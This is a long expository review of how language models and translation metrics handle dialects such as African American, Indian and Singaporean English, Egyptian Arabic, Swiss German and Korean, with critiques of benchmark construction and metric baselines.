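Whole questions did worse than single rules because one question can trigger many changes. If each change is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all eight changes in a question will be right 0.95⁸ = 66% of the time. Speakers passed a similar share of the Indian English rewrites, 66.1%. They passed 82.7% of the rewrites into Chicano English, which has fewer features that differ from SAE.

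The speakers then corrected the faulty questions. On questions about short passages, RoBERTa scored 81.8 in SAE, 76.1 in the rule-made Indian English version and 77.7 in the corrected version. Faulty or excessive changes therefore caused roughly 1.6 of the 5.7 points lost. When Ziems and colleagues trained the model on rule-made Indian English, its score on the corrected questions rose to 80.5. Training could not have raised the score this much if the questions had been unanswerable, so the model was responsible for most of the remaining loss.

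### Rewriting by speakers

For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues paid 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite questions from seven benchmarks of programming, mathematics, logic and planning. The resulting benchmark, ReDial, has 1,216 matched pairs of original and rewritten questions. In one word problem about paying for a school trip, "How much money is John missing" became "How much money John be missin'".

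Other AAE speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural. People who did not speak AAE then checked that the rewrites kept the original numbers and conditions, and GPT-4o flagged possible mistakes for them to inspect. Only one speaker rewrote each question, so some of the wording may reflect personal style.

In tests in late 2024, average accuracy fell from 59.7% in SAE to 52.9% in AAE. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, and that of o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 89.2% to 86.6%. About four-fifths of GPT-4o's loss came from the planning questions, where its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. The drop on those questions was much smaller, from 76.2% to 66.2%, when the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

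ReDial's speakers rewrote the instructions as well as the problems. "Encode the final answer" became "wrap that answer up", and one programming question gained an explanation of its example. GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement rather than an instruction to give the function that name. Automatic tests call a function by its name, so a correct program with the wrong name would fail. The failure is real for the user, but the benchmark counts a misunderstood instruction as a programming failure.

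Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found other faults in ReDial. It contained 16 duplicates, and some questions were corrupt, such as one that asked for a number in the "newman conway python_function" instead of the Newman–Conway sequence. Yang repaired the set and ran it on newer models. These are the results when the models reasoned step by step:

| Model | SAE, % correct | AAE, % correct | Difference, points |
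|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | −5.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | −4.2 |

Yang tested eight models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and all 16 scores were lower in African American English (AAE) than in Standard American English (SAE). GPT-5.5 lost about as much as o1 had two years earlier, although Yang's repairs to the questions make this a loose comparison. Many of the repairs restored questions to their original SAE sources, which may have raised SAE scores more than AAE scores.

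### Rewriting by language model

*Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) automated the rewriting with language models. GPT-4 wrote step-by-step guidelines for each feature, using eWAVE for dialects and essay collections for learners' English. Another model applied the features one at a time, and a third rejected any change it classified as altering the meaning. A researcher in second-language acquisition reviewed the guidelines.

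With these guidelines, "There are 66 fish in the fish tank" became "There's 66 fishs in the fish tank". The answer to the question stays the same, but a speaker who gave "fish" a regular plural would probably write "fishes".

Lee and colleagues rewrote six benchmarks into 38 varieties and tested seven models. Eighteen of the varieties are dialects, and the other 20 imitate the English of learners with ten different first languages at two levels of skill. Accuracy fell by up to 12.5% on the dialects and up to 46.3% on the learner varieties.

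The learner rewrites also risk invalidating the answer key. One turned "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" into "Joe has twice many car Robert". A reader can guess the meaning, but the comparison is no longer explicit, and the model used to check meaning accepted the rewrite. A wrong answer to this question is therefore weak evidence about the system being tested.

EnDive, another benchmark from 2025, also uses language models for its rewrites. Lin and colleagues had avoided model-generated rewrites for ReDial because a model that translates into a dialect may have the same biases that the test is meant to reveal. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) summarises EnDive's findings as consistent drops in performance across five English dialects and 12 datasets.

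### Three rules and their share of the loss

Researchers can apply rewriting rules one at a time, which is a clear advantage over having speakers rewrite the questions. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used Multi-VALUE to apply individual rules to three sets of multiple-choice questions: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google), SciQ (school science) and MMLU (57 subjects from accounting to religion). They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini, and concluded that three rules can explain most of the drop in performance in several dialects.

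| Rule | Example after rewriting | Change in accuracy, points | Questions it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "it" | How many kcal is it in one gram of ethanol? | −3.11 | 1,629 |
| "Y'all" for "you" | can y'all drive with a beer in texas | −1.26 | 1,377 |
| Null copula before a noun phrase | Alpha emission a type of what? | −0.96 | 5,911 |

On questions that a rule changes, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss caused by the whole dialect, and for 64% to 85% in the American dialects. These shares don't apply to the whole benchmark, because most questions contain neither "there is" nor "you".

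A rough calculation for AAE, which has all three features, gives a much smaller share. Multiplying each rule's effect by the number of questions it changes, and dividing by the 32,667 questions in the comparison, gives a combined loss of about 0.4 points. The full set of AAE rules lowered scores by about 1.4 points on average across the three models, so the three rules would explain a little over a quarter of the loss. Their true share may be higher, because effects can compound. In Singaporean English, three common rules together lowered scores by 2.0 points, while their separate effects added up to 1.2. Even so, a developer who improved a model's handling of only these three features would probably leave much of the AAE gap in place.

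Some of the loss from "y'all" may also come from a misapplied rule. The feature in eWAVE is a *plural* pronoun, but "you" in an exam question usually means one reader or people in general, so a speaker might never use "y'all" there.

### Losses measured from 100%

Pan and colleagues report accuracy losses of up to about 20%. To get these figures, they kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly in SAE. SAE accuracy in that group is 100% by construction, and the loss in the dialect is

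b/(a + b).

The calculation leaves out c, the number of questions that the model got right only in the dialect, so the result can show a loss or no change, but never a gain. A model that changes some of its answers when a question is reworded will show a loss even if it handles both varieties equally well.

The paper also gives results for all questions, so it is possible to compare the two measures. These are the changes on MMLU, in points:

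| Dialect | Gemma 2B, SAE-correct only | Gemma 2B, all questions | GPT-4o-mini, SAE-correct only | GPT-4o-mini, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | −6.0 | 0.0 | −2.6 | −0.7 |
| Appalachian English | −11.1 | +0.4 | −5.1 | −1.0 |
| Southern English | −16.2 | 0.0 | −7.3 | −1.3 |
| African American English | −14.9 | +0.1 | −7.4 | −1.8 |
| Indian English | −18.5 | +0.6 | −9.1 | −2.6 |
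| Singaporean English | −21.5 | 0.0 | −11.2 | −2.8 |

Gemma answered 34.1% of the SAE questions correctly, but 14.9% of those correct answers became wrong in AAE, a loss of about 5 percentage points. Its overall accuracy in AAE was 34.2%, so it must have gained about 5 points on questions it had got wrong in SAE. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%. Gemma was guessing on many of these questions, and its guesses changed when the wording did.

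The restricted measure finds questions that a model can answer in SAE but not in the dialect, and this kind of loss harms speakers. That is a good reason to look at b, but it doesn't justify leaving out c, because the same change of wording gave other speakers right answers they would not have had in SAE.

The gap remains when all questions are counted. On BoolQ, the AAE rules lowered scores by 3.5 points for Gemma, 2.8 for Mistral and 1.8 for GPT-4o-mini, and Singaporean English lowered Mistral's score by 5.6. These drops are smaller than the headline figure but are much better evidence of the gap.

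Another of the paper's tables exaggerates some gaps because it compares accuracy on all the SAE questions with accuracy on only the dialect questions that a rule had changed. GPT-4o-mini appears to lose 6.1 points on MMLU in Chicano English, where the rules changed 6,772 of 11,672 questions. Over the full set it lost 0.7 points, or about 1.2 points on the changed questions. The rest of the apparent loss arose because the changed questions were already harder in SAE.

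#### The same test in Egyptian Arabic

Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026), in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, applied the restricted measure in both directions. They compared two dialects of Egyptian Arabic: Cairene, the prestigious dialect of the capital, and Sa'idi, which many Egyptians associate with rural life and poor schooling. They used 24 grammatical features, such as the future-tense marker, to produce matching versions of questions from three Arabic editions of MMLU, and checked them by hand.

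On the benchmark written in Modern Standard Arabic, the model NileChat gave wrong answers in Sa'idi to 29.6% of the questions it answered correctly in Cairene. It also gave wrong answers in Cairene to 27.9% of the questions it answered correctly in Sa'idi. Its overall accuracy in the two dialects differed by only 0.6 points, so nearly all of the apparent loss in Sa'idi came from unstable answers rather than bias against the dialect.

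Jais, a model developed for Arabic, gave better evidence of a dialect gap. It lost 1.1 points overall in Sa'idi when one feature changed and 3.3 when two or more did. Eida and colleagues checked such differences with McNemar's test, which assesses whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. Jais showed the most consistent disadvantage for Sa'idi, and Llama the least.

Matched rewrites like these are still uncommon outside English. DialectBench, a 2024 collection, is much broader, covering 281 varieties from 40 groups of related languages and ten kinds of task. Such a broad collection can reveal score gaps worth investigating, but researchers need matched questions to tell whether dialect caused them.

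### Dialect or unfamiliar text

A model may do badly on dialect because the text is unlike most of its training data. If so, it should also do badly on misspelled SAE. To test this, Yang gave nine open models (1 to 12 billion parameters) several altered versions of the repaired ReDial questions. In some, a program swapped, dropped or inserted characters in the SAE text, or changed its capitalisation. Others were translations into six languages.

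Accuracy fell by 3.09 points on AAE, compared with 0.04 to 1.23 points on the noisy and translated versions. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the larger drop on AAE. By one measure, the AAE text was 1.65 times as unexpected to the models as the SAE text. SAE with 15% of its characters missing was 2.06 times as unexpected, yet it reduced accuracy less than AAE did.

Lin and colleagues found something similar in 2024. They added typing errors to SAE questions until these were as hard for the models to predict as AAE questions. The larger two of the three models tested still did worse on the AAE questions than on the SAE questions with typing errors.

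Yang also tested whether the accuracy gap comes from the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into pieces before a model reads it. A tokeniser may keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into three pieces. Making the nine models read the text one character at a time removed this difference, but the gap widened in five of them and narrowed in four. The splitting of AAE spellings when a model reads a question is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

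The noise experiment calls for caution because translation into Khmer or Yoruba lowered scores by at most 1.23 points, which is surprisingly little for models this small. Perhaps the models were guessing so often that the test could not detect some kinds of damage.

The more serious problem is that a program altered the SAE text while people rewrote the AAE text. The program kept the order of ideas and the phrasing of each instruction, whereas ReDial's speakers changed both and made the tone much more casual. Lin and colleagues found that "up" was among the five words that best separate the two halves of ReDial, because of phrases like "wrap it up", which plenty of SAE speakers also use. In a fairer control, SAE speakers would rewrite the same questions as they would explain them to a friend. If accuracy also fell by 3 points on those versions, the cause would be casual rewording and not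 AAE.

The Arabic study used a tighter control and got a different result. Eida and colleagues replaced each dialect form with an invented one in the same script and, for grammatical features, of the same length. On the Modern Standard Arabic benchmark, Jais scored 3.0 points lower with one invented form than with Cairene, and 1.1 points lower with one Sa'idi form. With two or more changes, the losses were 8.6 and 3.3 points. Jais evidently handled the Sa'idi forms better than the invented ones, though not as well as Cairene. Together with Yang's results, this suggests that some of the AAE loss in ReDial comes from rewriting whole questions, but the evidence isn't conclusive because the languages, models and features all differ.

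### Whether rules use too many dialect features

Speakers choose when to use a dialect feature. For instance, every AAE speaker in Labov's Harlem study sometimes kept the copula. A program that drops every "is" and adds habitual "be", "finna" and double negatives may produce sentences nobody would say, even if each change is grammatical by itself.

Ziems and colleagues acknowledged in VALUE that the density of dialect features "may appear exaggerated". *Lost in the Request* (2026), which tested email assistants on dialect text generated by rules, used the highest density and called it "a deliberate worst case". A loss measured at these densities is a poor estimate of the loss an ordinary user would experience.

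The objection that features are combined unnaturally is weaker for tests that apply a single rule. Existential "it" lowered accuracy by about 3 points when it was the only change to the question. In Multi-VALUE, most of the original loss also remained after speakers corrected the Indian English questions. However, these speakers were editing a program's output instead of writing their own questions, and may have accepted sentences with more dialect features than they would use themselves.

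ReDial also provides evidence against the claim that rules simply exaggerate the problem. When Lin and colleagues applied AAE rules to its SAE questions, accuracy generally fell further as the density of AAE features rose, but even the densest version lowered accuracy less than the speakers' own rewrites. This is strong evidence that rules leave out things that matter in real requests. Those things include casual phrasing as well as dialect, so the result doesn't show that the rule-made AAE was realistic.

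Rules can also produce too little dialect. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) describes rules for Korean dialects derived from recorded conversations. In written prose, the rules could be applied at only 22% to 62% of the rate in real dialect. For the Jeolla region, the rate was 5.4%, compared with 23.2% in real dialect. Even applying every rule at every opportunity did not reach the real rate, because there were too few rules.

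A benchmark designer therefore can't fix rule-generated dialect only by changing how densely it uses dialect features. Rules are best for comparing one feature with another, since everything else in the question stays the same. To estimate how much accuracy drops for dialect speakers, the designer needs questions that speakers wrote themselves, along with casual SAE versions of the same questions.

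## Metrics for translated and generated text since 2022

A sentence can have too many good translations to list in an answer key. Developers of translation and summarisation systems therefore usually estimate quality by comparing the output with a human reference, using metrics that do more than count shared words.

### How the metrics score a sentence

BLEU, published in 2002, counts the sequences of one to four words that an output shares with the reference. If pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, then

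BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

B is a penalty for short outputs. It equals e^(1 − r/c) if the output's word count, c, is less than the reference's word count, r, and 1 otherwise.

For the example reference "they are walking too fast", the table gives the share of matching sequences for a correct AAE sentence and a false SAE one.

| Length of sequence | they walking too fast | they are walking too slow |
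|---|---|---|
| One word | 4/4 | 4/5 |
| Two words | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Three words | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Four words | 0/1 | 1/2 |

Every word of the AAE sentence is in the reference, but because "are" is missing, no four-word sequence matches and the BLEU score is 0. Researchers usually compute BLEU over a whole test set, where such zeros are rare, or smooth the counts for single sentences. A common kind of smoothing raises the AAE sentence's score to 0.50, still below the false sentence's 0.67. A plain count of shared words ranks the AAE sentence higher.

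The metric chrF, from 2015, compares sequences of one to six characters and ignores spaces. It averages the share of the output's sequences found in the reference (precision, P) and the share of the reference's sequences found in the output (recall, R), and combines them as

chrF = 5PR ÷ (4P + R).

This formula gives recall more weight, so omissions lower the score more than additions do. The AAE sentence scores 0.73 and the false one 0.79. Spelling differences matter less than in BLEU, since "walkin" shares most of its characters with "walking". A later version, chrF++, also counts single words and word pairs. In all these metrics, the norm comes from the reference.

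BLEURT and COMET are learned metrics, built by training a language model to predict the scores that people gave to earlier translations, mostly in WMT, an annual translation competition. BLEURT reads the output and the reference. COMET also reads the source sentence, and some versions need no reference. Dropping the reference removes only one source of bias. Sun, Sellam and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text* that such metrics still depend on training data and groups of raters that leave out many dialects.

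Metrics trained on human ratings can easily pick up the raters' regional norms. In *FRMT* (Riley, Dozat and colleagues, 2022), professionals translated English Wikipedia sentences into the Portuguese of Brazil and of Portugal, and into the Mandarin of mainland China and of Taiwan. Raters from each region then marked errors in the translations for both regions. The average penalty was 1.73 for translations into the rater's own variety and 3.55 for those into the other. These penalties are fair if the task is to write for the rater's region, but a metric trained on them without regional labels will apply them to every task.

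Learned metrics are popular because they agree better with human raters. In the same study, BLEURT's correlation with the ratings was 0.65, compared with 0.58 for BLEU and 0.48 for chrF.

### Dialect robustness and dialect awareness

Sun and colleagues proposed three definitions for what a metric should do with dialect. Let y and y′ be two outputs with the same meaning in different varieties, d and d′, and let m be the metric. The metric has *dialect robustness* if

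m(y) = m(y′)

for every such pair. No metric in practical use would pass, since a difference in the last decimal place is enough to fail.

The relaxed definition compares the effect of dialect with the effect of a change in meaning. Here m takes two texts and scores their similarity, and φ(y) is a set of meaning-changing edits of y. The metric passes if

m(y, y′) > m(y, ỹ)

for every matched pair and every edit ỹ in φ(y). A sentence must therefore score as closer to its dialect version than to any edited version with a different meaning.

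A metric can pass the relaxed test and still have a large bias. Suppose it gives 1.00 to a copy of the reference, 0.80 to every dialect version and 0.75 to every false one. This metric passes, but a system that writes in the dialect scores 0.20 lower than one that writes the same content in the standard variety. Passing the test therefore does not establish that scores are fair, although failing it is strong evidence against a metric.

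Neither kind of robustness helps when a system should write Brazilian Portuguese and produces European Portuguese instead. For this case the metric also receives a tag naming the variety that the user wants. It has *dialect awareness* if

m(y, d) ≥ m(y′, d),

where y is in variety d and y′ is not. Because of the "≥", a metric that ignores the tag and always scores the two texts equally would also pass. To detect output in the wrong variety, a metric needs a strictly higher score for the right one.

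### Dialect rewrites against meaning-changing edits

The English test used pairs of sentences in American and Indian English, along with edits that changed the meaning. For example, the Indian English version of "as recently as April" was "recently only in April", since that variety uses "only" to mark focus. The edit that changed the meaning was "as recently as May". LaMDA, a Google language model, generated the edits by replacing, inserting or deleting a word or phrase, and one of the researchers checked that they changed the meaning. This left 115 sentences.

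For Portuguese and Mandarin, Sun and colleagues took the dialect versions from FRMT, which has human translations of the same English sentences for two regions of each language. They made the false versions by editing the English sentences and running them through Google Translate. There were 1,415 sentences in Portuguese and 1,252 in Mandarin.

The win rate is the share of sentences for which the dialect version scored higher than the false one. The table includes two other learned metrics that use no human ratings: PRISM, a paraphrasing model, and YiSi, which compares the internal representations of a multilingual language model.

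| Metric | English | Portuguese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| YiSi | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| BLEU | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| chrF | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

The 2022 preprint reports the same figures. Random guessing would give 0.5, and the relaxed definition requires 1. BLEURT, the best of the five, failed on about four in ten Portuguese sentences. COMET, tested separately on Portuguese and Mandarin, succeeded 53% to 54% of the time, with or without a reference.

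The English results are too uncertain to rank the metrics. With 115 sentences, the margin of error is about 9 points, so none of the five differs clearly from chance.

A win rate ignores how large the differences are. To estimate their size, Sun and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects regression for each metric:

σᵢⱼ = θᵢ + φⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here σᵢⱼ is the score of sentence i in condition j (a dialect version, a false version or an ordinary machine translation). θᵢ accounts for some sentences scoring higher than others in every condition, φⱼ is the average effect of the condition, and εᵢⱼ is the remaining error. The result of interest is φ for dialect minus φ for the false version, which should be positive.

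For BLEU, on its usual scale of 0 to 100, the difference was −12.0 in English and −8.4 in Portuguese. Of the five existing metrics, only BLEURT had a positive difference in all three languages, and the differences were small, at about 0.1 in English, 0.03 in Portuguese and 0.04 in Mandarin.

The regression and the win rates sometimes disagree. YiSi gave the dialect version the higher score in 53% of the English cases, yet the average difference was −0.05, because the margins were larger when the dialect version scored lower. BLEU gave the dialect version the higher score in only 35% of the Mandarin cases, but the average difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The regression is more relevant for comparing systems by average score, and the win rate is more relevant for choosing between two candidate sentences.

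All the metrics scored ordinary machine translations higher than translations of English that had been edited to change its meaning. Sun and colleagues concluded that the metrics could detect such changes and that the problem was specific to dialect rather than a general difficulty with paraphrases.

For Portuguese and Mandarin, the evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Two professional translators will word a sentence differently even if they come from the same city, and Riley and colleagues acknowledge that the FRMT pairs can differ in personal style as well as region. A fairer control would be a second human translation into the same variety. If BLEU also scored that below the false machine translation, much of the penalty would be due to ordinary differences between translators. The Indian English pairs avoid this problem because their differences are small, but there are too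 few of them to show whether the conclusion holds.

### Whether dialect versions mean the same thing

All three definitions assume that two sentences in different varieties can have the same meaning. The linguists Beatriz Lavandera (1978) and Suzanne Romaine (1981) questioned this assumption for differences other than pronunciation. Two sentences may be equivalent for one purpose but not for another. "He be working" and "he usually works" give an employer the same information, but a novelist could not swap them in dialogue without changing the character.

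Sun and colleagues reply that their test doesn't need perfect equivalence. They chose edits that change the wording slightly but the meaning a lot, such as negating the main claim. "Recently only in April" may differ slightly in emphasis from "as recently as April", but it is much closer in meaning than "as recently as May". A metric that scores the wrong month higher has therefore made an error, whether or not exact synonyms exist. They also accept that proving a metric robust would be much harder, because it would require edits so subtle that people might disagree about whether the meaning had changed.

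This is a good reply as long as the edits change the meaning more than the dialect does. Some of the examples the team gave LaMDA are not very convincing. One turns "he does a lot of things" into "he does a lot of funny things", and another only deletes "at the school" from a sentence about contacting a representative. If LaMDA produced many edits like these, a metric could reasonably rank some of them above a dialect version. A win rate below 1 would then overstate how often the metric was wrong.

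### NANO and the effect of model size

Sun and colleagues tried to make a learned metric more robust by adding a training stage, called NANO, before it learns from human ratings. In this stage, the model receives a sentence with a language or regional tag and predicts whether the two match, which they do in half of the examples. A sentence from Brazil, for instance, matches both "Brazilian Portuguese" and "Portuguese" but not "Indian English".

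The sentences came from a large multilingual web collection. A program identified the language, and the country code in the web address determined the region, so an English sentence from an address ending in ".in" counted as Indian English. This method is easy to apply but crude, and it can't distinguish AAE, or any other variety, from a standard variety used in the same country.

The training covered 95 regional variants of ten languages. Portuguese was not among them, so any improvement there had to carry over from other languages. The base models were three sizes of mT5, a multilingual language model from Google. These are the win rates after training on human ratings, with and without NANO:

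| Size of model | Portuguese, without | Portuguese, with | Mandarin, without | Mandarin, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| XL | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| XXL | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

At the XL size, NANO raised the win rate by 8 points in both languages. It also raised average agreement with human ratings on the 2020 WMT data from 49.2 to 54.2, so the extra robustness did not make the metric worse at judging translations. At the XXL size, it had almost no effect on either measure. English win rates barely changed at any size.

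A larger model helped much more than NANO did. Moving from XL to XXL without NANO raised the Portuguese win rate by 25 points. This gives some reason to expect that newer learned metrics, many of which use large models, would do better than the BLEURT of 2022, but they still need to be tested.

It is also uncertain whether NANO works by teaching the model about dialects, as Sun and colleagues expected. An XXL version given only general tags, such as "Portuguese" without a region, did about as well as one given regional tags, with win rates of 0.82 in Portuguese and 0.76 in Mandarin. This is weak evidence because NANO makes little difference at that size, but regional labels may not be what made the XL model more robust.

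Regional labels are necessary for dialect awareness. The team tested this on Mandarin by giving the metric a human translation and a tag, with a machine translation as the reference. These are the average scores with NANO:

| Model and tag | Taiwanese text | Mainland text |
|---|---|---|
| XL, Taiwan | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| XL, mainland | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| XXL, Taiwan | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| XXL, mainland | 0.78 | 0.81 |

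Sun and colleagues checked whether each text scored higher with its own tag than with the wrong one, which means reading down the columns. Their definition compares two texts under one tag, which means reading across the rows. Either way, the XL model passes and the XXL model fails for Taiwan. These scores are averages, but the definition applies to every pair, so even the XL result is only a first step towards showing that the model meets it.

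### Dialects without fixed spelling

Brazilian and European Portuguese each have a standard spelling, which a metric can learn from enough examples, but Swiss German has none. People often write Swiss German, but they spell by ear and habit, so two people from the same town can spell most of the words in a sentence differently. A metric for Swiss German therefore has to handle variation within a dialect as well as between dialects.

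Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography*, tested existing metrics on two Swiss German dialects, those of Bern and Zurich. Two translators translated 1,997 English news sentences into their own dialects as references. Ten translation systems per dialect translated the same text, and native speakers rated the results from 0 to 100. The raters saw the English source but not the reference, so they could not mark down spellings for differing from the translator's.

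The researchers first compared the metrics with the ratings using two correlations. The system-level correlation compares the average scores of systems, and the segment-level correlation compares scores for single sentences. For both, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

They also built a set of triples from translations that raters had given full marks. The first two sentences in a triple have the same meaning and different spellings, and the third is a meaning-changing edit of one of them:

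| | Sentence | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige behandlet worde | Six staff received treatment for injuries |
| B | Sächs Mitarbeiter sy wäg Verletzige behandlet worde | Six staff received treatment for injuries |
| C | Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige beschtraft worde | Six staff received punishment for injuries |

If the metric gives them scores s_A, s_B and s_C, it passes when

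|s_A − s_B| < min(s_A, s_B) − s_C.

The false sentence must score lowest, and the gap between it and the lower-scoring correct sentence must be larger than the gap between the two correct sentences. These are the results for Zurich. The last metric is a version of COMET that the researchers trained from a language model with extra training on Swiss German.

| Metric | System-level correlation | Segment-level correlation | Triples passed |
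|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.587 | 0.163 | 0.194 |
| chrF++ | 0.665 | 0.079 | 0.145 |
| COMET, 2020 version | 0.816 | 0.227 | 0.298 |
| COMET, 2022 version | 0.901 | 0.212 | 0.306 |
| COMET with Swiss German | 0.862 | 0.317 | 0.347 |

The system-level figures look reassuring because many scoring errors on single sentences cancel out over a large test set. Errors caused by spelling differences cancel out only if they affect all systems about equally. A system that consistently spelled words differently from the reference translator would lose points on almost every sentence, and a longer test set wouldn't correct this. Nine of the ten systems for each dialect came from one company, so their spelling may vary less than that of competing products.

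A correlation over ten systems is also a rough measure. It can be high because a metric separates one or two very good or very bad systems from the rest, which is little help to a developer choosing between two similar ones. COMET-Kiwi, which needs no reference, had a system-level correlation of 0.952 for Bern. But of the system pairs in both dialects for which the raters had found a significant difference, it put only 64% in the right order, fewer than BLEU did.

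#### What chance would give

Aepli and colleagues describe the best pass rates as far below a random rate of 50%. That random rate is right for Sun and colleagues' test, which compares two scores, but the rule for triples is harder to satisfy by chance.

Suppose the three scores have nothing to do with meaning or spelling, so each sentence is equally likely to come lowest. C will be lowest one time in three. The gap between the lowest and middle scores must then be larger than the gap between the middle and highest ones. For independent scores from a symmetric distribution, this happens half the time. The chance of passing is therefore

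1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 0.167.

The second factor depends on the shape of the distribution. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, with most of them bunched at the bottom, the chance is 1/9. If they bunch at the top in the same way, it is 2/9, and neither value is near one half.

With the corrected baseline, BLEU and chrF++ are close to chance, and the two existing versions of COMET in the table pass nearly twice as often as chance. The best rate in the main results, 0.347, is about twice chance. An appendix reports 0.452 for a model with extra training on Swiss German and five other languages. The learned metrics are therefore sensitive to meaning in these sentences, and the claim that they did worse than guessing is wrong. The paper's main conclusion still holds, since even the best metric failed on more than half of the triples.

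One-sixth is also an imperfect baseline. A and C are spelled the same except for one word, so a metric that responded only to spelling would give them almost the same score and therefore nearly always fail. A rate of one-sixth could come from a metric that responds to neither meaning nor spelling, or from one that responds a little to meaning and a lot to spelling.

#### Making the metric less sensitive to spelling

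Training the underlying language model on 500,000 Swiss German sentences from the web was the most effective remedy. For the Zurich dialect, it raised the segment-level correlation of the researchers' COMET model from 0.194 to 0.317. Adding random typing errors to the human-rating data, which requires no dialect text, raised it only to 0.233. Combining the two methods was no better than using the Swiss German text alone.

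The extra training sometimes made the metric worse for other languages. Its system-level correlation for translations from English to Chinese fell from 0.626 to 0.450. Adding text in five other languages, including Chinese, raised it to 0.636. A developer can therefore support a new dialect without making the metric worse for languages it already handles.

### Word lists and pseudo-references

Some evaluators avoid a general quality score and measure the choice of variety directly. Riley and colleagues listed English words with different translations in each region, such as "bus", which is *ônibus* in Brazil and *autocarro* in Portugal. They count how many translations contain the right region's word (a match) and how many contain the other region's word (a mismatch). The lexical accuracy is

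matches ÷ (matches + mismatches).

WERd, the word error rate for Arabic dialects, uses a table to count variants as the same word. The FRMT list instead accepts only the variant for the requested region.

A system that ignores the region scores 50%. If it writes *ônibus* every time, for example, it is right for all the requests for Brazilian Portuguese and wrong for all the requests for European Portuguese. Google Translate, which did not distinguish the regions in 2022, scored 50%. The largest version of PaLM, a Google language model, scored 93.2% in Portuguese and 83.6% in Mandarin. The human translators scored 98.6% and 94.4%.

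The lexical accuracy score depends on only 18 pairs of terms in Portuguese and 13 in Mandarin, and it ignores grammar and whether the translation is accurate. The smallest PaLM model had far higher lexical accuracy than Google Translate, but much lower BLEU scores in most tests. Word lists are also hard to use where spelling isn't fixed, because the list would need every spelling a writer might choose.

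Scoring dialect text with a word list is misleading if developers used the same list to create the training data. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* demonstrates this with Korean dialect text generated by rules. On the word-list score, a model trained on this text appeared to improve 119% as much as one trained on real dialect at using the right region's words, but only 72% as much when its output was compared with human-written references.

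To find out why, the author removed a fifth of the dialect words from the rules and scored the model only on those words. On a measure of dialect vocabulary in the output, the gain fell from 92% to 8% of the gain from real data. Three measures that did not use the list hardly changed. The model had mostly learned the listed words, which were the same words the metric counted. FRMT partly guards against this by excluding from its score any term that appears in the examples it gives developers.

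Alam, Ahmadi and Anastasopoulos (2023), in *CODET*, deal with a different shortage. Their benchmark covers 891 varieties of twelve languages, and many of the sentences have no human translation into English. They have a system translate both the dialect sentence x and its standard equivalent s, and use the second translation as a pseudo-reference:

score = m(T(x), T(s)),

where T is the translation system and m is a metric such as BLEU or COMET. In one example, Google Translate correctly turned a standard Italian sentence into "They stole the painting", but it merely copied the same sentence in the dialect of Alassio, a town in north-west Italy.

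The dialect is only in the input, so m compares two English translations and there is no dialect output to penalise. The score measures consistency rather than accuracy. A system that makes the same mistake in both translations gets a perfect score, while one that mistranslates only the standard sentence loses points.

### Tests on Arabic, Bengali and Korean in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated Sun and colleagues' comparison, or the test on Swiss German triples, with the metrics of 2025 and 2026. Several recent studies have compared metrics on dialect output in other ways. Most concern Arabic, whose dialects differ from the standard far more than Brazilian Portuguese differs from European Portuguese.

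The newest study, *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (Jon, Bondok and Bojar, 2026), had language models translate from English into Modern Standard Arabic and 15 dialects. It found that XCOMET-XL, a large learned metric from the COMET family, gives lower scores to correct dialect translations than to translations in Modern Standard Arabic. Supplying dialect references reduced this gap but did not remove it. The metric provides no way to specify which variety the user asked for.

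As a check, they had 100 Egyptian Arabic translations from each of four models rated for accuracy and for use of the right dialect:

| Model | Accuracy | Dialect | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2, 70B | 94.6 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96.3 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Command R | 93.4 | 86.8 | 90.1 |
| EuroLLM, 9B | 93.0 | 36.4 | 64.7 |

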